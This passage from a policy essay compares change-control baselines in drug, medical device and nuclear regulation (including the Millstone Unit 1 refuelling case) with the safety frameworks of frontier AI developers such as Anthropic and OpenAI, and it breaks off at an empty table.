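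A company that knew less about its process would have to treat the same blender speed as an established condition. In another version of the example, the company has not studied speeds and times in detail beyond its usual settings of 20 revolutions a minute for 20 minutes, so both settings are established conditions, as is the 5% limit. In an intermediate version, experiments have shown that any combination within 10 to 20 revolutions a minute and 15 to 25 minutes works. The company must stay within those ranges but no longer has to test each blend for uniformity.

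A company can therefore shorten its list of binding details by learning which ones affect quality. In the version with the analyser, the regulator relies more heavily on the measurement because it no longer relies on a fixed blender speed. So the company needs prior approval to change the analyser's method, whereas in the least-studied version it only has to notify the regulator of a change to the blender speed.

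Some elements remain binding even when a company knows more about its process. In a second mock example, about an antibody grown in cell culture, the culture temperature is binding for a company with little process knowledge but not for one that measures the results in real time. The test for microbial contamination is binding for both, because the culture step carries a known risk of microbial growth.

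Q12 includes some protection against abuse of this flexibility. Choosing established conditions should not lead a company to describe its manufacturing process in less detail. The company must record and manage unreported changes in its own quality system, where inspectors may check them, and it can lose the flexibility if that system has serious failures. A product lifecycle management document lists the established conditions, how the company must report changes to each, and any plans that authorise future changes in advance. The company updates the list when it submits changes, so an inspector can find the current binding elements in one place.

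Countries differ in how far they use the idea. The FDA published Q12 as final guidance in May 2021. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Note on EU implementation of ICH Q12* (2020), established conditions generally corresponded to information that companies already could not change without a regulatory procedure. But the agency considered the lifecycle document and Q12's additional risk-based methods for choosing established conditions incompatible with EU law at the time. A company with an online analyser therefore could not assume that Q12 would let it change its blender speed in Europe without a regulatory procedure.

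### Devices: the version last cleared

Many medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for sale. The manufacturer later needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use.

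To decide whether a change reaches that threshold, the manufacturer needs a version of the device to compare against. For non-software changes, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) specifies the version described in the most recently cleared 510(k). With each change, the manufacturer compares the modified device with that version and considers the cumulative effect of all changes since that clearance.

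Suppose the FDA clears an infusion pump whose battery lasts 8 hours, while the predicate's battery lasts 6 hours. Suppose also that losing more than an hour of battery life would count as significant. Over several years, the manufacturer makes four changes that each shorten the pump's battery life by 20 minutes.

Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer finds total losses of 20, 40, 60 and then 80 minutes, so the fourth change needs a new 510(k) even though it is no bigger than the others. If the manufacturer instead compared each version with the one before, it would find a loss of 20 minutes every time and never need a new 510(k). Comparing the pump with the predicate would not reveal a problem either, because the battery still lasts 6 hours 40 minutes after four changes.

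Reactor licensees use the updated FSAR, so in principle they measure each small loss from the level left by the previous one. The FAA starts from the configuration that the applicant is changing but considers earlier changes when it judges significance. Accumulation is easiest to see under the device approach, because the manufacturer measures the total directly.

The disadvantage is that the cleared version no longer describes the device in hospitals. A technician repairing the infusion pump needs its current design, and the manufacturer must document changes as part of its quality system whether or not they need a new 510(k). Under the four conditions set out earlier, a usable baseline has to be kept current, but for devices the baseline is split between two records. The manufacturer measures the total change against the cleared version, which stays fixed, and keeps a separate record of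 the current design.

The FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* explains that a manufacturer cannot amend or supplement an existing 510(k), so a change that the existing 510(k) does not cover requires a new one. The new submission should also describe earlier changes to anything that the first 510(k) for the device would have documented. For example, it should include a revised warning, but usually not a different resistor on a circuit board, because a 510(k) would not normally list the resistors.

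Once the FDA clears the infusion pump with a battery life of 6 hours 40 minutes, the manufacturer measures further losses against that version. Battery life could still decline over several clearances, but the FDA would have the chance to object at each one.

The 510(k) has no equivalent of a list of established conditions. Manufacturers must assess the risk of each change to decide whether it could have a significant effect, and the FDA acknowledges that manufacturers and FDA staff sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. An improvement can also count as a significant effect, so a manufacturer that redesigns a device to reduce a known risk will probably need a new 510(k). Passing routine tests does not remove the requirement if the change could significantly affect safety.

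### The references compared

A government agency accepts the reference in all of these regimes except the one for chemical plants, where the employer holds its own design specifications.

| Regime | Reference document | Who accepts it | What in it binds | How it is updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy nuclear facility | Safety basis: documented safety analysis and hazard controls | Department of Energy | The analysis and the controls | Contractor proposes revisions; the old version applies until the department approves the new one |
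| Chemical plant | Equipment design specifications | Employer | The specification that a replacement in kind must satisfy | Employer revises its records after a change |
| Power reactor | FSAR, as updated | NRC accepts the original and sets the rules for editing it | Functions or design features, and the methods of evaluation covered by the rule | Licensee records permitted changes; the NRC must approve others first |
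| Reactor quality assurance programme under Part 53 | Programme description | NRC | Commitments in the accepted text | Licensee revises it freely unless a revision reduces a commitment |
| Aircraft | Type certificate, including the type design and certification basis | FAA | The design, its limitations and the applicable rules | Approved changes add to the design; the FAA determines which rules apply to each change |
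| Drug | Approved application and labelling | FDA | Conditions established in the application, and the label; Q12 lets companies name the binding manufacturing details | Supplements and annual reports |
| Device cleared through a 510(k) | Device described in the latest cleared 510(k) | FDA | No itemised list; the test is the effect on safety, effectiveness or intended use | Only through a new 510(k) |

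## What happens when the reference is out of date or incomplete?

The 1962 change rule let US reactor licensees judge changes against the FSAR, but they had no general duty to keep the report current until 1980, when 10 CFR 50.71(e) was added. By then, a plant's safety analysis could be spread across the original report and many later supplements and amendments. Five of the oldest plants had no single document comparable to an FSAR.

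### The 1980 update rule

The purpose of the rule in the NRC's *Periodic Updating of Final Safety Analysis Reports* (1980) is to provide "an updated reference document to be used in recurring safety analyses" by licensees, the commission and others. Most licensees had two years to merge the original report and its supplements into one complete document, which would be the baseline for future changes. After that, they had to submit replacement pages at least once a year. Since 1992 they have been allowed to wait until after a refuelling outage, as long as updates are no more than 24 months apart. An update must cover changes to the plant and its procedures, the evaluations supporting them, and any analysis of a new safety issue that the commission requested.

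Under the rule, NRC staff could review the new pages but would not formally approve them. Licensees did not have to perform new analyses or recheck the whole report each time. *Proposed Generic Letter 98-XX* (Callan, 1998), an NRC staff paper, explained that they had to revise only the parts that their regulated activities had affected. An error in the original report could therefore remain through every update if nobody had reason to look at the equipment concerned. The NRC also asked for only as much detail as the original report had contained, so updates did not have to add detail to a thin report.

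### Refuelling at Millstone Unit 1

For most of its working life, Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Waterford, Connecticut, departed from the part of its FSAR that covered the storage pool for used fuel. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, though less as time passes. During refuelling, operators move fuel into the pool, where a cooling system carries the heat away. The load on that system depends on how much fuel they move and how long after shutdown they wait to move it.

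The FSAR covered two cases. In the normal case, operators moved part of the core after 150 hours, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the "abnormal" or "emergency" case, they moved the full core after 250 hours, and the pool also needed the reactor's shutdown cooling system.

In practice, the company routinely moved the full core. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), it began moving the full core before 250 hours had passed in ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, and before 150 hours in seven of those ten. In one further outage, it began moving part of the core before 150 hours. It did not evaluate any of these departures under 50.59.

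In most of these outages, the heat exceeded the design capacity of the pool's heat exchangers. Operators connected the shutdown cooling system to make up the difference, and between 1980 and 1991 they did this without a written procedure. The combined cooling always kept the pool within its temperature limit, and the NRC found no actual safety consequences. But the company had not checked beforehand that the cooling would be sufficient with the shorter waiting times.

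In June 1988, the company missed an obvious chance to notice the mismatch when it applied to store more fuel in the pool. Its supporting analysis assumed waits of 150 hours for a third of the core and 250 hours for all of it. Nobody who prepared or reviewed the application asked whether the plant refuelled that way.

The NRC had missed the inconsistency too. Eight days before that application, the company told NRC staff in a meeting that it unloaded the full core. In a 1995 letter to a senator, the NRC's chairman said regional staff had known of the practice. The agency's inspector general found that the inspectors stationed at Millstone had not realised that unloading the full core was inconsistent with the FSAR's normal case.

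### How the case came to light

The issue first came up in June 1992, and the company reported it to the NRC in October 1993. The report described a hypothetical case in which operators began moving the full core at 150 hours. It left out the dates of at least seven outages in which operators had begun sooner. In April 1994 the NRC recorded a violation but did not issue a citation, because it did not know how often this had happened.

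The case drew much more attention in August 1995, when George Galatis, an engineer at the utility, and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC. According to the NRC's summary, they alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years and had obtained licence amendments through false statements.

The company had already applied to make full-core unloading its normal practice. The NRC approved this on 9 November 1995, on condition that the company follow specified controls and update the FSAR to match. The NRC later told the company that the approval relied on design changes, revised procedures and tighter controls that earlier refuellings had lacked. The approval therefore did not show that the old practice had been acceptable. In December the NRC required the company to report under oath what it had done to ensure that the plant would operate according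 to its licence and FSAR.

Two years later the NRC fined the company $2.1 million for wider problems at Millstone, including failing to keep the plant as its licensing documents specified and failing to correct known faults promptly. The company kept all three reactors shut for about two years and never restarted Unit 1.

In 1999, the NRC cited the company for starting refuelling too early, but not for routinely unloading the full core. The figures of 150 and 250 hours were clear limits on when refuelling could start. The words "abnormal" and "emergency" could imply that full-core unloading would be less frequent, but the NRC could not conclude that they were a specific commitment to limit it. The agency had also encouraged full-core unloading as a way to reduce risk during shutdowns.

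### Was Millstone unusual?

The utility investigated why its FSAR was inaccurate, and *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) summarised the findings for the commission. The original FSAR contained errors and omissions, and staff did not fully understand how the plant's licensing and design documents were related. The company's administrative process would not have kept the FSAR accurate even if staff had followed it precisely.

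Between January and April 1996, NRC inspectors compared selected parts of other plants' FSARs with the plants themselves. *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements* (Taylor, 1996) reported 219 discrepancies from 70 sites. Inspectors found at least one at more than 85% of plants. About 85% of the discrepancies were minor, and roughly 20 might require a change to a plant.

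Eight cases were serious enough for the NRC to take or plan stronger enforcement action. Seven of these involved design errors or poorly performed modifications, and poor use of 50.59 was a significant cause. In one of the eight, ventilation dampers had been installed in reverse and stayed that way for about four years because the licensee and the NRC were slow to follow up.

These results suggest that inaccurate FSARs were common but rarely dangerous. Thompson's review also found few significant safety problems outside the utility's own plants. But Taylor cautioned that an FSAR contains only a small part of the information behind a plant's design. Inspectors had found much more significant deficiencies in calculations and modifications at some sites, including Millstone and Haddam Neck, another of the utility's plants. At Millstone, the NRC concluded that engineering failures, including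 the failure to update the FSAR after modifications, had reduced safety margins for some equipment, sometimes for long periods.

The NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f) Regarding Adequacy and Availability* (1996), sent to every commercial reactor licensee on 9 October, sought "added confidence and assurance" that plants were staying within their design bases. Licensees had to explain how they controlled their designs and configurations, how they found and corrected problems, and why they believed their plants and procedures matched the design bases. The NRC planned to use the answers to decide where to send inspectors.

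### Departures and omissions

The reviews uncovered two kinds of fault that need different repairs. At Millstone, the plant departed from the document. An inspector can find this fault by comparing the two, but the comparison does not show which should change. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, some licences limited control-room operators to eight-hour shifts. Much of the industry later moved to 12-hour shifts, and most of the plants concerned had the limit changed or deleted. A few overlooked it and unintentionally broke their licences, without harm to safety. These plants needed a new licence condition, whereas the plant with the reversed dampers needed a physical repair.

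The reference can also omit something important, in which case a plant can match its FSAR exactly while violating a condition that the NRC relied on. Thompson described a case at Maine Yankee, where the licensee had not met certain conditions on the use of a computer code. NRC staff had relied on these conditions when they approved the code, but had stated them only in their own evaluation. Under earlier staff guidance, such conditions belonged in the FSAR or the licence, depending on their importance. The NRC left this advice out when it reissued the guidance in 1989.

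Many omissions resulted from the way people applied the update rule. Neither the NRC nor the industry had read it as requiring licensees to add new design bases or commitments arising from new regulations, generic safety issues or enforcement cases. NRC staff reported this gap in 1992 but advised against a broader reading, saying that adding everything would be neither cost effective nor of substantial benefit to safety. The commission accepted their advice in 1994. Staff also did not systematically review licensees' updates.

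An omission weakens change control because 50.59 applies to the plant as the FSAR describes it. Thompson noted that newer plants tended to have more detailed FSARs than older ones, so more of their information fell within the scope of the rule. Two licensees could therefore make the same modification, and only the one with the more detailed FSAR would have to evaluate it.

### Should a licensee be able to delete detail?

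A third fault arises when a licensee removes detail from the FSAR. The result resembles an omission, but the licensee has created it deliberately and may benefit from it, because later changes to the deleted item may no longer count as changes to the plant "as described".

The commission's staff had opposed most deletions, but in May 1997 the commission directed them to let licensees remove obsolete and less meaningful material. NEI sent the NRC draft guidelines that November, and Callan attached them to the staff's proposal in April 1998.

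NEI argued that the reports had become unwieldy. Some early FSARs filled only a few volumes, while later ones ran to 20 or more. They included start-up test results and descriptions of construction programmes that had long ended. NEI said that removing such material would focus the report on information that engineers and regulators still used.

NEI also wanted to delete technical detail that only implemented a stated requirement. For example, an FSAR might require a motor to have enough power to open a valve against a given pressure, and also list the motor's horsepower. NEI would have allowed licensees to delete the horsepower. It argued that this would not weaken change control, because licensees interpreted 50.59 broadly and would keep evaluating changes thoroughly.

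Callan's staff accepted some deletions but acknowledged that these would narrow what the rule covered. If a licensee replaced a detailed piping diagram with a simplified one, it would no longer have to evaluate changes to some minor components, because the FSAR would no longer describe them. NEI was relying on licensees to do more than the rule required, and a licensee could stop doing so without breaking the rule. Deleting the motor's horsepower would also make a loss of margin harder to notice, as losing the backup pump's description did.

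The staff proposed to bar licensees from removing anything that the regulations required an FSAR to contain. They also encouraged licensees to set up a process for controlling deletions, and to tell the NRC in the next periodic update what they had removed and why. An inspector could use that record to identify deletions that were not apparent from the current report, but the staff did not make it compulsory.

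Licensees also removed material "at their own risk". A licensee might delete the description of some equipment and then change the equipment without a 50.59 evaluation. If an evaluation against the original description would have found that the change needed NRC approval, the licensee could face enforcement action. This gave licensees a reason not to use deletion to get around the rule, but enforcement depended on the NRC discovering both the deletion and the later change.

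The staff also rejected NEI's proposal to drop historical material required by the regulations, such as the initial test programme. NEI's members considered this material burdensome to maintain. The staff replied that truly historical material would never change, so keeping it should take little effort. Licensees could move it to an appendix or a separate volume.

Callan concluded that the NRC could not endorse NEI's draft in full without changing its regulations, and preferred that NEI revise the draft. Some deletions matter less under the 1999 version of 50.59, which also covers parts that the FSAR doesn't mention if they affect a function it describes. That protection fails if the licensee has deleted the function from the FSAR as well.

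### Rebuilding the record

Some licensees had begun rebuilding their records before the Millstone case. In the 1980s, inspectors found that licensees had made modifications that impaired safety systems because they did not firmly understand the available margins. The NRC reported that these findings prompted many licensees to review their design documents and reconstruct missing information.

After Millstone, the NRC gave licensees an incentive to search for errors in their FSARs. For two years from October 1996, it would normally not take enforcement action over errors that licensees found themselves and corrected. Callan proposed to end this leniency on schedule for inaccurate statements but to allow more time for missing information, because licensees had been waiting for guidance on what the FSAR should contain. They would have six months from the final guidance to complete the information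 on the systems most important to safety, and 18 months to complete the rest.

Only part of the money and work involved is known. In 1997 and 1998, the NRC budgeted $4.5 million a year for 12 design inspections, or $375,000 each. Callan estimated that about 1,000 NRC staff would each need eight hours of training on the new FSAR guidance, or about four person-years in total. At one Millstone reactor, outside engineers reviewed about 300 changes made over its operating life. These were only a sample of the changes that had gone through 11 secondary procedures, such as those for revising drawings and instrument settings.

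The two-year shutdown at Millstone probably cost far more than the inspections, but an inaccurate FSAR was only one of the problems the company had to fix.

Thompson's paper listed 18 possible actions, including a requirement for licensees to compile all their licensing commitments into the FSAR or a similarly controlled document. It warned that this could significantly affect licensees, who might have to review everything they had ever submitted to the NRC. The staff also doubted that the longer-term actions would pass the NRC's test for imposing new requirements on existing plants, which generally calls for a substantial increase in safety. They recommended starting with the cheaper steps, such as clearly identifying new commitments and checking FSARs during inspections, and using the results to decide whether to go further.

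Part 53, the 2026 rules for new reactors, requires more from the start. Under the eCFR's *Updating Final Safety Analysis Reports* (2026), operating licensees must update the FSAR at least every 24 months and include the cumulative effect of changes on the plant's margins to its safety criteria. This should expose a series of small losses of margin that each seemed acceptable alone. But the licensee reports only the effect since the previous update, so seeing a decline over 20 years will require adding up ten or more reports.

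## Do frontier AI safety frameworks meet the conditions of a baseline?

An engineer at a US reactor compares a proposed change with one report, the FSAR. Someone doing the same at Anthropic or OpenAI would first have to choose between two documents, because each company has a safety policy and a separate framework for complying with the law.

### The texts in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets capability thresholds and commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. Some of the safeguards it pairs with the thresholds are Anthropic's own plans, while others are recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow if its competitors don't. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and covers further legal requirements in separate documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025. The latest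 version of the policy appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth since September 2023.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it in August 2026. OpenAI still applied the framework's thresholds in September and does not appear to have released a finished replacement by early December.

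OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the public summary of the safety framework that the company maintains under the EU's code of practice. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

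OpenAI's two documents define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe under the second document but not the first. Some thresholds match almost word for word, including those for helping novices make biological weapons. If the rewrite changes one of these thresholds in the Preparedness Framework and OpenAI doesn't update the Frontier Governance Framework, its staff will have two different thresholds for the same capability.

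The evidence on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is older. It comes mainly from a study of frameworks published before February 2026, and the companies may have revised theirs since.

### Are the frameworks specific enough?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas, which are how developers identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and govern the whole process.

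A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% if it partly addresses the criterion with sparse detail, 50% if it addresses it moderately well, and 100% if it meets it to the highest standard. Discretionary language lowers the score, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency.

The median developer scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers calculated that a developer that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%. This is higher than any individual score because different developers are strong on different criteria.

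These totals measure the quality of a risk management policy, which overlaps only partly with its usefulness as a baseline. A developer loses points for having no risk officer, for example, even if its thresholds are clear enough for anyone to check. The scores for defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a developer will accept, are more relevant. Every developer scored below 25% on this. Stelling and colleagues argue that without an explicit tolerance, a developer sets its acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. An explicit tolerance gives outsiders a reference point that makes any weakening of standards visible.

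Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for most of its risk categories and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". The framework gives a figure for severity, the 50 deaths or $1 billion, but no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. If OpenAI put the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000 for one model and 1 in 1,000 for the next, a reader could see that the risk had risen tenfold but not whether it had passed the limit. This is like recording the backup pump's flow but not the 90 litres a minute that the plant needs.

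The study has several limits. The researchers scored published commitments, not practice, so a careful developer that publishes little would do badly. They gave credit for having a threshold even if the developer had set it too high to be useful. They acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The 34% is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and does not apply to the version now in force.

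### Thresholds that two people could check

Parts of the frameworks are almost specific enough for two competent readers to reach the same answer. Meta describes a scenario in which a model, without human help, carries out an entire break-in to a corporate network that is fully patched and uses multi-factor authentication. The description contains no number, but two security teams could each build such a network and test whether the model gets in.

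One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for the pace of AI progress to double, compared with both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Two analysts with the same measurements should therefore agree that a year with a 40-fold gain falls short.

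They might not agree on the rest of the test, which is that automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons leaves more room for disagreement. A model reaches it if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the task with 2021 tools and 10 succeed, while 14 of another 100 succeed with the model's help. The framework does not specify whether 4 more successes in 100 is meaningful. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold, but it then makes a "holistic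 judgment" based on all the evidence.

Comparisons with an existing safeguard can be more definite. Anthropic plans to keep filters against chemical and biological misuse that are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. An engineer replacing a filter could test the original and the replacement against the same attacks. If the original let through 5 attacks in 100 and the replacement let through 8, the replacement would fall below the baseline. The policy does not specify the attacks, so the company would have to keep a fixed set of them along with the original filter.

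*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) applies affordance analysis to OpenAI's policy. This method examines how strongly a document pushes people towards an action, for instance by demanding, requesting or encouraging it. The paper finds that the framework requests evaluation of three risks (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement) but demands evaluation of none, and that it encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. The framework also gives low priority to 21 of the 24 categories in a repository of AI risks compiled at MIT.

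The title of this analysis makes a stronger claim than some of the framework's wording supports. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches a High threshold, and calls for a halt to development when a model reaches a Critical one. However, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises on safeguards, so the outcome depends on their judgement. The count of 21 missing categories measures coverage. A document can be precise about three risks and omit the rest, and a change that affected only an omitted risk would then go unnoticed, as could happen at a reactor with an incomplete FSAR.

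In 2024, when Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, it argued that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

Drug regulators draw nearly the opposite conclusion from limited knowledge. Under the ICH's Q12 guideline, the less a company knows about its blender, the more of the blender's settings are binding. That works because the company has already made acceptable tablets at those settings. An AI developer has no proven settings for a model it has not built, so Anthropic's argument is reasonable for future models. It is weaker for a model already on sale, because the developer could record that model's safeguards and keep them unchanged until it had evidence for changing them.

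### Has anyone else accepted the text?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including from models they use only internally, but it doesn't require the state to approve that framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

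The law's approach is "trust but verify", according to a November report of that name from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The state trusts developers to design their own practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can then verify the developers' claims. An official can therefore check whether a developer followed what it wrote, but nobody in government has to agree beforehand that the text describes an acceptable level of risk.

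This arrangement could discourage the detail that a baseline needs. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. If the policy had promised only "regular" evaluations, nobody could have shown that this round was late. Anthropic disclosed the lapse at a time when no law imposed fines for it, then extended the interval to six months. Under SB 53, a developer that writes "every three months" takes on a legal risk that it might avoid by writing "regularly".

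The state can counter this incentive by setting a minimum level of detail. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California is deciding how detailed frameworks should be as it begins to implement the law, and they expect this and other early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. A demanding standard would give officials more text to hold developers to, though the state still would not be approving each framework.

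It also matters which document the law covers. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for California's law, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The fine for violating a framework might not apply to commitments that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. The same might be true of Anthropic's best-known policy, which is separate from its compliance framework.

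New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired. If these follow California's closely, officials in both states will also enforce texts that developers wrote, without approving them first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, developers' frameworks also served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Reactor licensees, by contrast, write their FSARs to meet requirements that the regulator has set.

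The European Union comes closer to providing outside acceptance. A developer can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The AI Office therefore has a standard for judging the framework, but receiving it does not amount to approving it. Officials may also see more than the public does, because OpenAI publishes only a summary of its European framework. If the full version is more specific, the AI Office could use it to check a change that outsiders could not.

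Under a rule like the NRC's for reactor quality assurance programmes, the developer would need the AI Office to accept some revisions, not just receive them. The developer would have to submit any revision that reduced a commitment, and could adopt it only once the Office had agreed or a fixed period had passed.

Someone within the company other than the author usually approves the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. The board's approval is a check on the people who write the policy, but it is still internal because the directors are responsible for the same company.

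Anthropic also commissions a third party, about once a year, to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not judge whether the outcomes were good enough. The NRC's 1996 inspections were similar, except that they checked plants against reports the NRC had already accepted. Most developers have less internal oversight than Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 at 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also 0%.

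California's treatment of AI frameworks is most like the federal rule for chemical plants, whose owners hold their own design specifications. But a valve specification generally draws on engineering standards that people outside the plant wrote and tested, and AI developers have few such standards. Anthropic argues that its recommendations would best be implemented by third parties with authority to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

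### Are the frameworks up to date?

In 2026, a model called Astra became a test of whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was current. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework contains no safeguards for such a model and requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

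In August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached this level. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had, and that it was the first model to receive the designation. When Astra reached this level, OpenAI had not yet written the part of its framework that covers such models.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A significant amount of research on Astra and cybersecurity also remained paused until it could meet a tougher security standard. It is hard to tell whether these pauses satisfied the instruction to halt, because the framework does not define "further development". The NRC could not treat the word "abnormal" in Millstone's FSAR as a firm commitment,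 and the instruction has the same weakness.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before it updated its framework. By August it was adding more monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, set out initial guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. Anyone who wanted to know OpenAI's current practice that autumn had to combine a policy from April 2025 with several later announcements. Engineers at US reactors faced a similar task before the 1980 update rule. OpenAI's newer practices may well be safer, but the framework is a poor reference for judging the next change to them.

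Anthropic revises its policy much more often. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about four to six weeks apart, so the text is fairly recent, but it leaves some details to other documents. Anthropic may change the specifics of its protections against chemical and biological misuse as long as they remain at least as robust, and it publishes the updates in its risk reports, which appear every three to six months. Someone checking a change to a safeguard would therefore need the latest report as well as the policy.

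Regular review dates would help prevent a gap like OpenAI's. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally assesses its legal framework at least once a year. The Preparedness Framework sets no fixed interval for updating its risk categories and provides for updates "periodically" or after significant new information. Google DeepMind's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

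A recent framework can still fail to match what a company does. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model's properties and test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Updating the framework would not have fixed this, because the company's practice had departed from the document, as in Millstone's early refuelling.

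### Who may change the text, and do they explain why?

Anthropic has the most fully documented procedure of the five developers. It must publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. Its page of current and past versions (Anthropic, 2026) also has marked-up comparisons for several updates. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

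The log usually includes the reasons for changes. In July, for example, Anthropic stopped promising to share completely unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and promised to share them with at least 200 employees. It explained that some of the information was highly sensitive and that the company was growing.

The change log is least detailed for the largest change. The log for version 2.0, from October 2024, has eleven entries, most of them with an explanation. The log for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026, has two sentences, one of which refers readers to an online post where Anthropic (2026) discusses some of the thinking behind the changes. The company's page has no marked-up comparison for this version. So much of the text was new that a comparison might have been unreadable, but without one, readers have to work out for themselves what became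 of each old commitment.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, oversees the Preparedness Framework and considers whether new research justifies updating it. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The second version of the Preparedness Framework has a change log and explains why OpenAI revised the framework, including why it split the Model Autonomy category into separate risks. Blockport lists the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel among those who may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework.

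None of these procedures sets a stricter test for revisions that reduce a commitment. Anthropic's board follows the same steps whether a revision strengthens the policy or weakens it. The nearest equivalent to a stricter test is Anthropic's statement that it will "strive to avoid" making a published safety goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. This statement does address reductions, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has complied.

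Under SB 53, a developer has 30 days after making a material change to its framework to publish its justification, so the new text may already be in use when the public first reads the reasons. A Department of Energy contractor, by contrast, has to wait for approval before it follows a new safety basis.

Reasons for revisions matter because some revisions are improvements. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. They also found that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation unless developers publish change logs and reasons. xAI's final framework, published in August 2025, omitted specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. For risk governance, which includes decision-making, oversight and transparency, Google DeepMind scored 12%, Meta 15%, xAI 16%, OpenAI 35% and Anthropic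 49%.

### The five developers against the four conditions

The table combines the current Anthropic and OpenAI documents with older frameworks from the other three companies. The percentages are scores from Stelling and colleagues, and Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its policy. The entries on acceptance assume that all five companies are large enough for SB 53 to apply.

| Developer | Specific enough to compare against | Accepted by someone other than the author | Kept current | Changed only through a controlled process |
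|---|---|---|---|---|
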